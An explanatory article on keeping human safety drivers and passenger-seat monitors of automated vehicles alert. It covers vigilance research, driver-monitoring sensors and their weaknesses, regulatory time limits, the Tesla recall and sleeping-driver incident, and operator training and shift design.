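About 14% of supervisors, or one in seven, will go through 1,000 hours, roughly a working year with plenty of breaks and other duties, without a dangerous error to catch. If the software becomes ten times safer, 82% will. These supervisors may all be excellent, but neither they nor their employer can tell whether they are from their experience on the road.

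The same errors are common across a fleet. A hundred cars that each drive ten hours a day make two dangerous errors a day in total. If supervisors catch 90% of these, they miss one every five days on average. A company's managers may therefore see serious errors regularly, while nearly every supervisor ends the day thinking the car drives well.

A supervisor's experience makes looking away seem harmless. If a dangerous error occurs once every 500 hours, the chance that one begins during a five-second glance at a phone is about 1 in 360,000, so someone can take thousands of such glances without any consequence. But a supervisor who looks away a tenth of the time will, on average, miss the start of a tenth of the dangerous errors.

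Laboratory studies can't reproduce signals this rare. The 60 drivers in the simulator encountered between 48 and 96 dangerous vehicles an hour, 24,000 to 48,000 times the rate in the robotaxi example. In a 1969 experiment described in the 2025 review, Baddeley and Colquhoun varied the share of events that were signals from 2% to 36%. People were less likely to detect a signal when signals were rarer. They also became more reluctant to respond as the watch went on, especially when signals were rare. Supervisors who wait months for a dangerous error can reasonably be expected to do worse still, but nobody can tell from these results how much worse.

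Minor errors might keep supervisors in practice. McWilliams and Ward cite an analysis of a partially automated vehicle on real roads that needed its driver to intervene only once every 150 to 250 miles. At 20 mph, that is once every 7.5 to 12.5 hours, or about once a shift. If the same car made a dangerous error every 10,000 miles, only one in 40 to 67 of these interventions would matter much for safety. The others would at least give the supervisor a reason to keep watching. But if most of them involve a car that is too timid, the supervisor may get used to prompting the car to go instead of holding it back.

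### Objections from real traffic

Laboratory signals are quite unlike hazards in traffic. Mackworth's double jump was brief and meant nothing, and the stopped vehicles in the fog were visible for only a third of a second. A truck across the lane is large, stays in view and could kill someone. According to the National Academies chapter, people detect a signal more often when it stands out or when it lasts longer, up to about four seconds. An attentive supervisor should therefore catch a higher share of obvious hazards than the simulator results suggest.

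Busy scenes may also hold people's attention better than a clock does. The same chapter describes experiments by Adams and colleagues in which participants watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline in performance, though they missed many signals throughout. But when another researcher had people watch three displays at once, the decline was steeper than usual and began with the first signals. Nobody has fully explained the difference, so a developer can't assume that a busy street will keep a supervisor alert.

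Some driving studies find only a modest decline. In *Mind the road*, a recent simulator study that also recorded brain activity, participants' responses to hazards did not slow overall during the drive. They slowed slightly with the automation on and stayed about the same in manual driving. This is a much milder decline than Greenlee and colleagues found in 2018, though *Mind the road* measured how quickly people responded, while the 30% refers to hazards they failed to detect. Manual drivers also showed fatigue, holding their lane less steadily over time. A tired supervisor should therefore be compared with a tired driver, whose responses to hazards seem to slow less.

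There is little evidence from real roads. Of the 20 studies of drivers' vigilance that McWilliams and Ward list, only two took place on real roads, one with 22 people for an hour and the other with 10 people for about 13 minutes. None of the 20 used a drive longer than an hour, so even if all of them had found no decline, they would be weak evidence about vigilance in the sixth hour of a shift.

The strongest objection to applying these studies to paid safety operators is that most participants were students or other volunteers, who had nothing to lose by missing a hazard and would never supervise that car again. Paid operators have training, a job to protect and often a good idea of where the software tends to go wrong. These advantages matter, especially the last, because an operator who knows that a car misjudges a certain junction can get ready before reaching it.

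Pay and training have not prevented lapses in vigilance in other watching jobs. Radar observers over the Bay of Biscay were paid, trained and motivated by the war, and professional German train drivers kept operating their safety device in a steady rhythm while barely alert. *An expert novice comparison of lifeguard specific vigilance performance* cites vigilance decrements in air traffic control and military surveillance, and concludes that how soon they appear depends on the task. Declining vigilance may also lead professionals to do what their employer forbids. According to *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*, a driver whose vigilance has declined tends to be vulnerable to distraction and drowsiness, and is likely to turn to something other than driving or monitoring.

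A developer should plan for even good operators to become somewhat less vigilant within the first half hour, and should not count on perfect detection before then. Half an hour is a cautious planning figure, not a measured limit for robotaxis. How often operators need breaks also depends on the route, the time of day and how much else they have to do.

It is hard to find published figures on how the share of driving errors that paid safety operators catch changes over a shift. Companies already log when an operator takes over, so they could count takeovers by time since the operator's last break and compare operators on the same route with the same software. A falling count would be a warning sign. Takeover logs leave out missed errors, so to find those a company would also have to search recordings of drives in which the operator did nothing, including the many that ended without a crash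 because another driver braked or the lane was empty.

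## Monitoring the supervisor's attention

A company can learn from takeover counts that a supervisor has stopped watching, but only days later. Attention monitoring, also called driver monitoring, is meant to detect the lapse as it happens. Sensors in the cabin record the position of the supervisor's hands, head or eyes, and software infers whether the supervisor is watching the road. If the software infers that they aren't, the vehicle warns them and may eventually stop. No sensor measures attention directly, so each method can miss a lapse or warn a supervisor who is watching.

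### Hands on the wheel

The cheapest method uses the power steering's existing torque sensor, which measures the twisting force on the steering column. A hand on the wheel usually adds a small, irregular force, and the software assumes the driver has let go if it detects none for several seconds. But a relaxed driver on a straight road can hold the wheel without turning it and get a warning anyway. In some cars, a weight hung on one side of the wheel is enough to register as a hand, according to *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* by Mütze (2024), who works on automation at ETSC, a European road-safety organisation.

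A touch-sensitive wheel has a conductive layer under its cover. A hand changes the layer's electrical capacitance, as a finger does on a phone screen, so the driver doesn't have to push or pull the wheel for the hand to be detected. This removes many of the false warnings, though the sensor can miss a hand in a thick glove or register a conductive object as a hand. Neither type of sensor detects where the driver is looking, so a driver can watch a film with a hand on the wheel.

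Steering can also reveal drowsiness in an ordinary car, because tired drivers wander within the lane and correct abruptly. Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates the safety of new cars, classes this in *Safe Driving Driver Engagement* as indirect monitoring, which infers the driver's state without a sensor pointed at the driver. The method is of little use for monitoring supervisors because the automation does the steering. Azimi and colleagues point out that measures based on the vehicle's movement typically describe the driver only after the driver has taken back control.

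### What the camera measures

A camera on the steering column or dashboard can observe the supervisor while the automation drives. Infrared lamps light the face, so the camera works in the dark without dazzling anyone. The software finds the face in the picture, then locates points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. It compares their positions with a three-dimensional model of a head to estimate which way the head is turned. It estimates gaze by measuring where the pupil sits in the eye, often relative to the lamp's reflection on the cornea. It then extends a line from the eyes into a model of the cabin and checks whether the line meets the windscreen, a mirror, the touchscreen or the supervisor's lap.

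If the estimated angle is off by 5 degrees, the line lands about 6 centimetres from the right place on a surface 70 centimetres away. Such a small error matters because a phone held at the top of the steering wheel may be within 6 centimetres of the supervisor's line of sight to the road.

Some systems track mainly the head because it is easier to measure than the eyes. They are good at detecting what Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement* (2026) calls an owl movement, in which the person turns their head and the eyes follow. In a lizard movement, the eyes move while the head stays almost still. A supervisor who reads messages with a lizard movement appears to face the road, so a developer should test both movements. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2025) also has testers twist round to look at a rear head restraint for up to five seconds with both hands on the wheel,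 a distraction that no hand sensor would detect.

To detect drowsiness, the software measures how far the eyelids are open. A common measure is PERCLOS, the share of time, often over a minute, in which the lids cover at least 80% of the pupil. It detects the slow blinks of a tired person but responds too slowly when someone has just fallen asleep, since three seconds with closed eyes raise a one-minute PERCLOS by only 5 percentage points. A system therefore needs a separate timer for continuous closure. Looking down also lowers the eyelids, and some people's eyes are naturally narrow, so the software has to adjust to each face.

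Cameras can also fail when an operator's sunglasses block infrared light, low sun overwhelms the lamps, or a hand on the wheel hides the face. Official approval does not cover all of these problems. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/* (2023), which govern distraction warnings in new vehicles, specify a test driver with no glasses, hat, mask or beard, unless the manufacturer chooses otherwise. A company should therefore test the camera on each of its operators, in the sunglasses they wear to work.

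Researchers also measure heart rate, sweating and brain activity, which can change while a person's outward behaviour stays the same. These signals are not yet a sound basis for deciding whether an operator is fit to continue. In the takeover experiment by Azimi and colleagues, they did not vary with the task as consistently as a fleet manager would need.

### From a glance to an automatic stop

A developer who uses gaze to judge attention has to define which directions count as watching the road, how long a person may look elsewhere, and what the car does when that time runs out. UN Regulation 171 defines these in detail for Level 2 systems. It comes from a United Nations forum whose vehicle rules apply in Europe and Japan, among other places, but not in the United States.

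Under the original text published by the European Union, the manufacturer lists the areas that matter for driving, such as the road and mirrors. The list cannot include the dashboard or instrument panel. According to Mütze, ETSC had asked for that exclusion because carmakers could otherwise have treated a long look at the central touchscreen as part of driving.

The times below are the latest permitted after the driver looks away while travelling at more than 10 km/h. The distances are calculated for a constant speed.

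| Time since the driver looked away | What the car must do | Distance at 25 mph | Distance at 65 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Ask the driver to look at the road | 56 m | 145 m |
| 8 seconds | Give a stronger warning with sound or vibration | 89 m | 233 m |
| 13 seconds | Tell the driver to take control immediately | 145 m | 378 m |
| 18 seconds | Begin to bring itself to a safe stop | 201 m | 523 m |

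A manufacturer may act sooner or skip a stage. The first request must add sound or vibration to the visual signal unless the system can tell that the driver has seen it. This is sensible because a person looking at a phone is unlikely to notice a new symbol behind the steering wheel.

A warning after five seconds comes too late for a supervisor with a time budget of 2.1 seconds, as in the earlier example of the stalled truck. Monitoring can't help someone who looks away just as a hazard appears, but it can make this happen less often by reducing how much of the shift they spend looking away.

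The regulation has a separate rule for hands. The car must prompt the driver to hold the wheel after five seconds with hands off, or ten if it can confirm that the driver's eyes are on the road, and must add sound or vibration within another ten seconds. Mütze explains that under the older rule, the first warning could come as late as 15 seconds, and a driver could travel for about a minute without holding the wheel, which is two kilometres at 120 km/h.

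One weakness is that a driver can reset the inattention timer with a brief glance at the road. The glance must last long enough for the situation, but the only fixed minimum is 200 milliseconds. If a system used a single timer and that minimum, a driver could look at a phone for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2, and repeat this indefinitely without a warning, looking away 96% of the time. The regulation requires manufacturers to deal with repeated short glances, for instance by requiring a longer look at the road, but does not specify how many glances are too many.

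A second counter, which adds up the time spent looking away from the road, solves this. A review for the European Commission found one published threshold of more than two seconds in total within any six-second period. The phone user would exceed it during the first glance. But an operator who checks a mirror and then a blind spot could also exceed it, unless the software counts those places as part of the road.

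If the driver's inattention triggers more than one automatic stop, the regulation also requires a lockout that keeps the assistance off until the car is restarted. This at least inconveniences an owner, but a paid operator could restart the car and carry on with the shift, so the employer needs a lockout that only someone else can lift.

### Different limits in different places

The European Union also requires distraction warnings in vehicles that people drive themselves. Since 7 July 2026 this has applied to all new regular-production cars, vans, trucks and buses, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Eyes On*, though manufacturers do not have to use a camera. The system must warn a driver who has been distracted for 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, or for 6 seconds between 20 and 50 km/h.

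The longer limit at low speed is hard to defend. A car at 49 km/h can travel 82 metres in the 6 seconds allowed before a warning, while at 50 km/h the warning has to come within 49 metres. Mütze objects that the lower speed range covers residential streets, where children and cyclists are most likely to be near the car. The rule makes more sense as a way of sparing drivers unnecessary warnings in slow traffic, but a robotaxi company should not copy it.

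The EU clock also runs only when the driver looks down far enough, generally more than 30 degrees below eye level. On a surface 70 centimetres ahead, that is at least 40 centimetres below the eyes. Mütze calls systems that meet only this minimum virtually useless, because drivers often hold or mount their phones higher. This is slightly too harsh, since the test points include the instrument display and touchscreen when they are low enough, but a phone clipped to the top of the dashboard can fall completely outside the rule.

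Drivers can switch the EU warning off, but it comes back on when they restart the vehicle. The European Commission also tells manufacturers to minimise false warnings and forbids systems that identify the driver. The systems may retain only the data they need to function. An employer who wants reports of sleepy operators therefore can't rely on the warning system built into a European car, and has to install a separate one and tell staff what it records.

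Manufacturers want good star ratings from Euro NCAP, although it cannot ban a car. Auto Express' *Euro NCAP car crash safety ratings* reports that drowsiness and distraction monitoring, previously worth two points, would be worth 25 from 2026. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) sets the limit for a single long distraction at 3 to 4 seconds. The programme also assesses repeated short glances, sleep and drivers who stop responding. Its testers drive each car on real roads, and a system can lose its points if they find it too annoying.

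| Rules | Limit for one long look away | What backs it up |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 171, original version | 5 seconds, dashboard included | Automatic stop, then lockout after repeated stops |
| EU distraction warning | 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, 6 seconds at 20 to 50 km/h, for downward looks | A warning that the driver can switch off |
| Euro NCAP, 2026 | 3 to 4 seconds | Points toward a safety rating |
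| United States, federal rules | None for Level 2 systems | Investigations and recalls after a defect comes to light |

Mütze argues for a two-second limit on glances away from the road, citing a 2006 study of drivers on real roads in which longer glances at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. That study covered ordinary driving, without automated steering. Looking away is safer under driver assistance as long as the automation works, but the driver is probably less ready when it fails. A two-second limit would also interrupt many harmless glances. For the general public, something near Euro NCAP's range is probably a fair compromise. An employer can set a lower limit because it can remove distracting screens, train its operators to expect the warnings and stop them from switching off the monitoring system.

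ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) explains that a new version of the UN rules lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways and lets the car begin manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. The car can also do this on city streets if the driver's hands are on the wheel. The UN forum adopted this version in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). The new version also strengthens the monitoring requirements, but monitoring depends much more on the camera when the driver's hands are off the wheel.

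GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) records that Norway welcomed the stronger monitoring but worried that the extended features came too close to automated driving. China's representative asked whether anyone had checked that the earlier version was safe enough before changing it. The chair of the group that drafted the changes replied that each version added new uses and was not meant to fix safety problems, which does not answer the question. The chair of the parent body said he would welcome safety data from any country.

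In September 2025, China's industry ministry published a draft national standard that would require Level 2 systems to check both the driver's hands and gaze. This would be close to the UN approach, but carmakers need the final text before they can set their timers.

### Tesla's recall and the phone

American regulators have had to use recalls to address weak monitoring. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States, nearly every one it had sold there, because the controls on Autopilot might not be enough to prevent misuse. Autopilot is Tesla's older Level 2 system, which at the time relied heavily on steering torque to check that the driver was engaged. The remedy was a software update that made the visual warnings more prominent, added checks when drivers switched on automatic steering, and suspended the feature for people who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

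NHTSA closed its investigation of Autopilot in April 2024 after concluding that Tesla's checks on drivers were too weak for such a permissive system. In 59 of the crashes it examined, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact, and in 19 of these it was visible for ten seconds or more. In those 19 cases, a camera system working to the time limits in Regulation 171 would have had time to give at least two warnings if the driver was looking elsewhere throughout, but it would have done little for a driver who was already looking ahead.

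When NHTSA closed that case, it opened a query into whether the recall had worked. Cars with the update had continued to crash, and part of the remedy required the owner to opt in and could easily be reversed. Making a safeguard against inattention optional is a basic design error, because the drivers most likely to decline or undo it are often those who need it most. A company with paid operators can avoid this error by making the settings inaccessible from the car.

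Tesla has since relied more on its cabin camera. In 2024 it began letting FSD drivers skip the regular tug on the wheel when the camera showed them looking ahead. This was reasonable, because gaze is better evidence than torque of whether a person is watching. More troublingly, Musk said on X in December 2025 that the current version of FSD would let drivers text, depending on the surrounding traffic. Most American states ban texting while driving, and Mütze cites a sixfold increase in crash risk when people read or write texts on a handheld phone in ordinary driving.

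Limits on looking away should depend on things that don't require good perception, such as speed and the type of road, unless a separate system judges whether the road is empty. A glance away is usually less dangerous in light traffic than at a busy junction, which is a reason to relax the limits on an empty road. But if the driving software makes that judgement, it can make the same errors the driver is supposed to catch. If it fails to detect a stopped truck, it may treat the road as clear and let the driver use a phone while approaching the truck.

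### Whether monitoring changes what drivers do

Cameras generally detect deliberate inattention sooner than steering-wheel sensors do. In a test the American Automobile Association published in 2022, people drove four cars on a California highway and ignored the road on purpose. The two cars with cameras warned them about 50 seconds earlier on average than the two with steering-wheel sensors. Because the drivers were trying to beat the systems, the results are weaker evidence of how the systems respond when an operator's mind gradually drifts.

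In a study of ordinary use published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in 2024, 14 people borrowed a Tesla for a month and set off nearly 3,900 attention warnings while using Autopilot. In about half of these cases, they had at least one hand on the wheel but weren't turning it enough for the torque sensor to detect. Escalated warnings became rarer after the first week, but the drivers also spent more time on other activities as they learned how the reminders worked, so they had apparently learned to avoid escalated warnings rather than to supervise the car.

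IIHS rated the safeguards in 14 partial automation systems in March 2024. To score well, a system had to monitor the driver's gaze and hands, escalate its warnings quickly, slow the car if the driver did not respond, and then lock the driver out. None was rated good. One system from Lexus was acceptable, one each from General Motors and Nissan were marginal, and the other 11, including both of Tesla's, were poor. The Tesla software dated from before the recall, so the ratings don't show whether the remedy helped. The ratings also cover features rather than crashes, so a system could in principle score well and still fail to keep its driver able to supervise it.

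The most relevant evidence for employers comes from Fitzharris and colleagues (2017), who studied a camera system that detected signs of fatigue in commercial drivers. Compared with a period when the system gave no warnings, warnings in the cab reduced fatigue events by 66%. When the system also alerted the employer in real time, the reduction was 95%. These drivers were steering their vehicles themselves, not supervising self-driving ones, and the researchers counted fatigue events detected by the same system, not crashes. Still, the difference suggests that alerts work much better when someone other than the tired driver also receives them.

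It is harder to establish whether monitoring prevents crashes under driver assistance. The Office of Senator Markey (2026) complained to NHTSA in June that manufacturers have to report crashes but not the miles their vehicles drive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports. It also said that Tesla regularly redacts the details of crashes involving FSD. Researchers would need both the mileage and the crash details to compare crashes before and after a change in monitoring.

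Crash figures also depend on the definition of a relevant crash. According to the letter, Tesla counts a crash as involving FSD only if the system was on in the five seconds before it, while NHTSA uses 30 seconds. If an alert wakes a driver, who grabs the wheel, switches the automation off and hits a barrier eight seconds later, Tesla's figure would leave out that crash, although a study of attention warnings should count it.

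### Eyes on the road, mind elsewhere

These limits all concern where people look, but many of the drivers who crashed in the Volvo experiment by Victor and colleagues were looking ahead. ETSC objects to the new UN rules because eye tracking cannot detect whether a person facing the road is thinking about something else.

One gaze-based measure of attention in the review for the European Commission is the percentage of a minute in which the eyes stay within 8 degrees of the centre of the road. A low percentage suggests distraction, but a very high one can also be a bad sign, because people who are deep in thought tend to stare ahead and check mirrors and side streets less. A timer that resets whenever the eyes face forward would not detect this kind of inattention.

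Software could also compare the supervisor's gaze with the positions of pedestrians and vehicles that the ADS has detected. If the supervisor never looks toward a cyclist at the kerb, they probably don't know that the cyclist is there. This would be better than a simple timer, and Azimi and colleagues cite eye-tracking studies that link paying attention to relevant parts of the scene with being ready to take over. However, the software can't warn the supervisor about an object it hasn't detected, and undetected objects are a large part of the reason for having a supervisor.

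A supervisor who looks straight at a cyclist may still expect the car to slow down by itself, and no camera can measure that expectation. Developers should therefore treat good gaze-tracking results as necessary but not sufficient for safe supervision.

### When half the alerts are wrong

Because supervisors are attentive most of the time, even an accurate monitor can produce more false alerts than correct ones. Suppose the software judges short intervals of equal length. The supervisor is inattentive in 2% of them. The software detects 90% of these but also gives an alert in 2% of the intervals when the supervisor is attentive. In 10,000 intervals,

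inattentive and detected: 200 × 0.90 = 180

attentive but warned anyway: 9,800 × 0.02 = 196

Of the 376 alerts, 180 are correct, or about 48%. In general, if p is the share of inattentive intervals, d the share of these detected and f the share of attentive intervals with a false alert,

share of alerts that are correct = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

If each interval lasts ten seconds, a supervisor who watches for six hours gets about 81 alerts, or one every four and a half minutes, and roughly 42 of them are false. A conscientious operator will soon find the system insulting and may start to silence the alerts by reflex, like the train drivers who operated their pedal while barely awake.

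If the software catches 99% of inattentive intervals instead of 90%, the share of correct alerts rises only to about 50%. Reducing the false-alert rate from 2% to 0.5% raises it to 79%. A company choosing between two cameras should therefore ask about false alerts first. It should request figures from long drives by people like its own operators, because a demonstration in which somebody looks at a phone shows only that the camera can detect phone use.

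The software can also wait for two suspicious intervals in a row before alerting the supervisor. If its errors were independent and each lapse lasted long enough, it would detect 81% of lapses and give false alerts only 0.04% of the time, so nearly 98% of alerts would be correct. But real errors are not independent, because sunglasses that cause an error in one interval will cause another in the next. Waiting also delays the alert by ten seconds, which is far too long if the supervisor's eyes are closed. It would be better to use a short time limit and a gentle tone for glances away, and keep the loud alarm and the call to the control room for serious and persistent evidence.

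### The safety driver who fell asleep

In November 2025 a rider posted a video of a Tesla safety driver asleep at the wheel of a robotaxi in San Francisco. The rider said that the driver fell asleep at least three times and that the car's beeping woke him each time. According to Electrek's *Tesla Robotaxi ‘safety driver’ caught sleeping on video*, the rider reported this through the app, mentioned having videos, and had received no answer more than a week later. Another user described a similar ride, probably with the same driver. The number of episodes comes only from the rider, but the video shows the driver asleep and the monitoring system apparently waking him.

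The monitoring worked in a narrow sense, because the driver woke up. Electrek fairly criticizes it for not detecting his drowsiness before his head dropped, especially by the third time. The more serious failure is that the ride continued after he first fell asleep. An alert can wake a driver, but it can't make up for his lack of sleep, and the car still relied on him to supervise when he had just shown he couldn't stay awake.

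If Regulation 171 had applied in California, its lockout might not have stopped him either. The lockout is compulsory only after more than one automatic stop, and a driver who wakes at every warning never triggers one. The regulation also requires another way of detecting drowsiness in a driver who has been inactive for a long time, but it leaves the countermeasures to the manufacturer. For paid operators, the count towards a lockout should include every time they fall asleep, even if they wake before the car begins to stop.

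A reasonable procedure would distinguish a glance from sleep:

| What the monitor detects | Response in the car | Response by the company |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Tone or vibration | Log it; no call |
| Several in a short period | Stronger warning, lower speed where traffic allows | A call to the operator, and a break at the next convenient stop |
| Eyes closed for a few seconds, or a dropped head | Loud alarm at once | End the ride at the next safe place and send a replacement |
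| No response to the alarm | Automatic stop, off the road if possible | Call the operator and riders, and send medical help if nobody answers |

The company has to decide in advance how the car gets to a safe place after an operator falls asleep. If the operator is alert enough after the alarm, they can pull over within a minute or two. Otherwise the automation has to pull the car over with nobody fit to supervise it, which is risky, but less so than finishing a long trip that way.

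Because many alerts may be false, a person in the control room should check the video before treating any alert as proof of sleep. Three closed-eye alerts in one ride are not independent evidence if the driver wears glasses that confuse the camera. A few seconds of video will usually show whether the driver is asleep. Someone must be assigned to look at it; Uber was recording its safety drivers in 2018 but made little use of the footage. The rider in San Francisco had to act as the reviewer, and nobody replied.

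Operators also need to be able to report that they are tired before the camera detects it. If a first report of drowsiness costs them a day's pay, they will keep quiet and try to stay awake, and the company will learn of their drowsiness from an alarm or a passenger.

### Who monitors the monitor in the passenger seat?

It is not publicly known whether Tesla checks the attention of its safety monitors in the front passenger seat. Electrek mentions no system that would detect a monitor in Austin falling asleep. Tesla's cabin camera sits near the rear-view mirror and can film both front seats, so the company could review the video or run similar software on it.

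The rules are written for drivers, so they offer little help with monitoring a supervisor in the right-hand passenger seat. Regulation 171 requires a belted person in the driver's seat before the assistance can start, and the EU rule bases gaze measurements on the driver's eye position. Software built to these rules can't simply treat the passenger as a driver, because from the passenger seat the road, mirrors and touchscreen lie in different directions, the mirrors show the wrong view, and the wheel sensors are out of reach.

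A developer would have to set up the system again for that seat. A camera should face the monitor directly, and the system needs a map of the cabin and limits specific to that seat. Since the monitor's hand rests beside a button, a touch sensor there could confirm that the hand is ready, but it would have the same weakness as a touch-sensitive wheel. Talking to riders is part of the job, so the software has to allow a quick look over the shoulder but not a long conversation facing backwards.

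Attention monitoring is needed at least as much for a safety monitor in the passenger seat as for a safety driver. A driver who falls asleep may wake with hands near the wheel and feet near the pedals, but the monitor has only a button. The monitor's hands are also idle for most of the day, and riders who see an empty driver's seat are likely to assume that the employee beside it is watching.

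## Selecting, training and scheduling on-board operators

Attention monitoring catches some lapses as they happen. A company can also try to make lapses rarer through the operators it hires, the faults it trains them on and the hours it schedules them to watch.

The most detailed public guidance is a voluntary best practice for test drivers of Level 4 and 5 vehicles, published by the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an American industry group (AVSC, 2019). Daimler, Ford, General Motors, Toyota and Uber's self-driving unit contributed to it. SAE International then revised its own guidance, J3018, to incorporate this material. The current edition, *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (SAE International, 2020), covers many of the same topics, from training and workload to debriefing. Because it draws on the AVSC document,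 agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

PAS 1884, *Safety Operators in Automated Vehicle Testing and Trialling* (2021), is a free guide from BSI, Britain's national standards body. It covers selection, training, skills tests and refreshers. The UK government's *Code of Practice* combines legal requirements for trials with recommendations, and its 2023 edition leaves most numbers to the employer. The code's home page, the Department for Transport's *Trialling automated vehicle technologies in public* (2019), lists a further update in June 2026 to simplify and clarify the safety driver requirements.

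### Choosing people

AVSC recommends hiring people who have held a licence for at least three years and have no serious traffic violation in the last three. Applicants should also pass a driving assessment, a drug test and a criminal background check. The 2023 UK code strongly recommends several years' experience with the type of vehicle.

Screening out dangerous drivers doesn't identify people who are good at monitoring a self-driving car. AVSC also suggests using interviews and questionnaires to find applicants who like new technology but expect it to fail. The Volvo experiment by Victor and colleagues gives this some support, because the drivers who crashed reported much more trust in the car than those who didn't. But applicants can easily guess the right answers to the questions. A company would learn more by having each applicant supervise a car on a closed track for an hour and seeing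 how they respond when the car makes a mistake.

Companies seem to hire mainly for driving ability. In *Work with AI and Work for AI*, Chu, Zong and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 safety drivers from eight Chinese companies. All eight companies looked for long driving experience, quick responses and good habits. Sixteen of the drivers had worked freelance on gig platforms and eight had driven taxis. That experience helps them anticipate other road users' actions, but driving a taxi gives them no practice at sitting still while the car drives itself.

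### Training, from the classroom to the road

AVSC's programme begins with manual driving, including stopping distances, evasive manoeuvres and how to notice when one's attention is slipping. Trainees then learn how the ADS works, what each sensor does badly and how to tell whether the automation is on. They must pass written and practical tests before they supervise on public roads.

On the closed course, trainees first watch the car deal with scripted actors in situations where the instructors know what it will do. The instructors introduce faults only after this, either by giving the car a situation beyond its abilities or by running it in a degraded state. This order makes sense because trainees can't recognise that the car has missed its usual braking point unless they know where that point is. AVSC allows simulators for the most dangerous scenarios but not as a replacement for practice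 in the vehicle, and it rules out deliberate faults on public roads.

AVSC sets no minimum number of training hours or faults handled and no pass mark, so how much practice a paid operator needs remains a matter of judgement. The Volvo experiments provide some evidence that a little training isn't enough, as 16 of 60 people still crashed after half an hour of it.

A trainee who expects a fault every two minutes practises reacting but not watching. Spacing faults about an hour apart is expensive, because twenty of them take half a working week. A reasonable compromise is to teach the movements in short sessions with many faults, then run a few long sessions in which a fault comes late or not at all.

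Trainees also need to practise deciding when to intervene. The interviewed drivers supervised Level 3 and Level 4 cars, and Chu and colleagues describe the drivers' main duty as judging whether the car could handle a situation and taking over before danger arose. The drivers preferred practice to theory, and learning from colleagues to taught lessons. A company can therefore have experienced operators go through recordings of real takeovers with trainees.

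The last stage is supervised work on public roads. The trainee may start by riding along or acting as co-driver, then supervises the car in increasingly difficult traffic while an experienced operator checks their performance.

### Briefings and refreshers

A software update can make an operator's knowledge of the car out of date. If the update makes the car brake later and nobody tells the operator, they may not realise that they now have less time to act after a missed braking point.

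AVSC recommends briefing the crew at least once a day on the route, the weather, known limitations and any software changes since their last test. After the trip, the crew reports unplanned takeovers and odd vehicle behaviour to the engineers. A company short of time should still brief the crew on software changes, because operators cannot observe these for themselves as they can the weather.

Operators should return to the closed course for refresher training, since they may hardly ever use their emergency skills on the road. AVSC recommends testing them periodically on driving and on the current version of the ADS, at intervals set by the employer, with extra training after a poor performance or a long absence. An outside auditor can check whether employers follow these practices. According to AVSC, the certification company TÜV SÜD audited how the developer Argo AI selected, trained and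 oversaw its test drivers.

### Numbers, discretion and evidence

The table sets AVSC's recommendations beside the 2023 UK code.

| Subject | American consortium | UK code, 2023 edition | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving experience | At least three years | Several years | Mostly judgement |
| Amount of training | Employer decides | Employer decides | Evidence that brief instruction is not enough, but no established minimum |
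| Personal phones | Banned for the operator; banned for the co-driver while the ADS drives | Existing law on screens still applies | Strong evidence from ordinary driving |
| Breaks | 15 minutes every two hours, then adjusted | Employer decides | Vigilance research points to shorter watches |
| Daily hours | Employer sets a limit, guided by federal transport rules | Employer decides after consulting drivers' hours rules | Borrowed from other jobs |
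| Crew | At least two people in early testing | Consider a second operator | Mostly judgement |

### Hands, feet, phones and talk

AVSC says a monitoring system might check whether hands are on or near the wheel, but it has no rule for feet. Holding a foot over the brake shortens the stopping distance by a few metres, but few people can do it comfortably all day. It would be reasonable to require operators to hold a foot over the brake near junctions, crossings and pedestrians, and to let them rest it beside the pedal on an open road. Operators should keep their hands close enough to take the wheel but not press on it, since pressure can accidentally switch off the automation.

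The UK code advises operators to keep looking where a driver normally would, because other road users look at the person behind the wheel. A pedestrian who sees the operator looking away may wrongly conclude that the car hasn't noticed them.

A ban on personal phones is easy to justify, because the Google employees who tested the company's highway automation in 2012 and 2013 used personal devices extensively despite being on camera. Headphones, which AVSC also bans, can keep an operator from hearing an alert.

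AVSC's advice to limit conversation to the safe operation of the car is more doubtful. It makes sense at a busy junction, but on an empty highway silence may leave the operator bored and sleepy. Mackworth found that even a telephone call restored his watchers' performance. A company could allow talk about the road at any time and other talk only on quiet stretches, and tell riders that the operator may stop answering.

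Some employers give operators other work. *Inside AV safety*, an account by the outsourcing company TaskUs of its own research, describes field operators who take manual control, give roadside support and help passengers. In AVSC's view, the test driver's sole responsibility is to keep the vehicle safe. An operator who also has to keep customers happy has a reason to look away from the road and perhaps to avoid braking hard.

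### Breaks, shifts and nights

AVSC's baseline of a 15-minute break every two hours looks too lenient. Vigilance usually declines for the first 20 to 35 minutes and then levels off, so the operator would spend at least 85 minutes of each two-hour watch with reduced vigilance. Fatigue may begin even sooner. *Predicting Driver Fatigue in Automated Driving with Explainability* (2021), which tested 20 people in a Ford simulator, cites earlier studies as grounds for expecting signs of passive fatigue after as little as 15 minutes.

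Google's early test is often a reason given for short sessions. Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues, in *Waymo’s Fatigue Risk Management Framework*, report that 66% of sessions longer than 30 minutes contained careless behaviour, compared with 11% of sessions shorter than 15. Every participant had been clearly inattentive at some point by the end of the programme. But a longer session also gives a person more chances to misbehave. If the short sessions lasted ten minutes on average and the risk stayed at 11% for every ten minutes, then

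share of sessions with careless behaviour = 1 − 0.89^(minutes/10)

This gives 50% for a one-hour session and 65% for a 90-minute one. Much of the sixfold difference could arise without any decline in attention, depending on how long the long sessions were. The figures are better evidence that two hours of training did not keep the employees attentive than that attention drops after half an hour.

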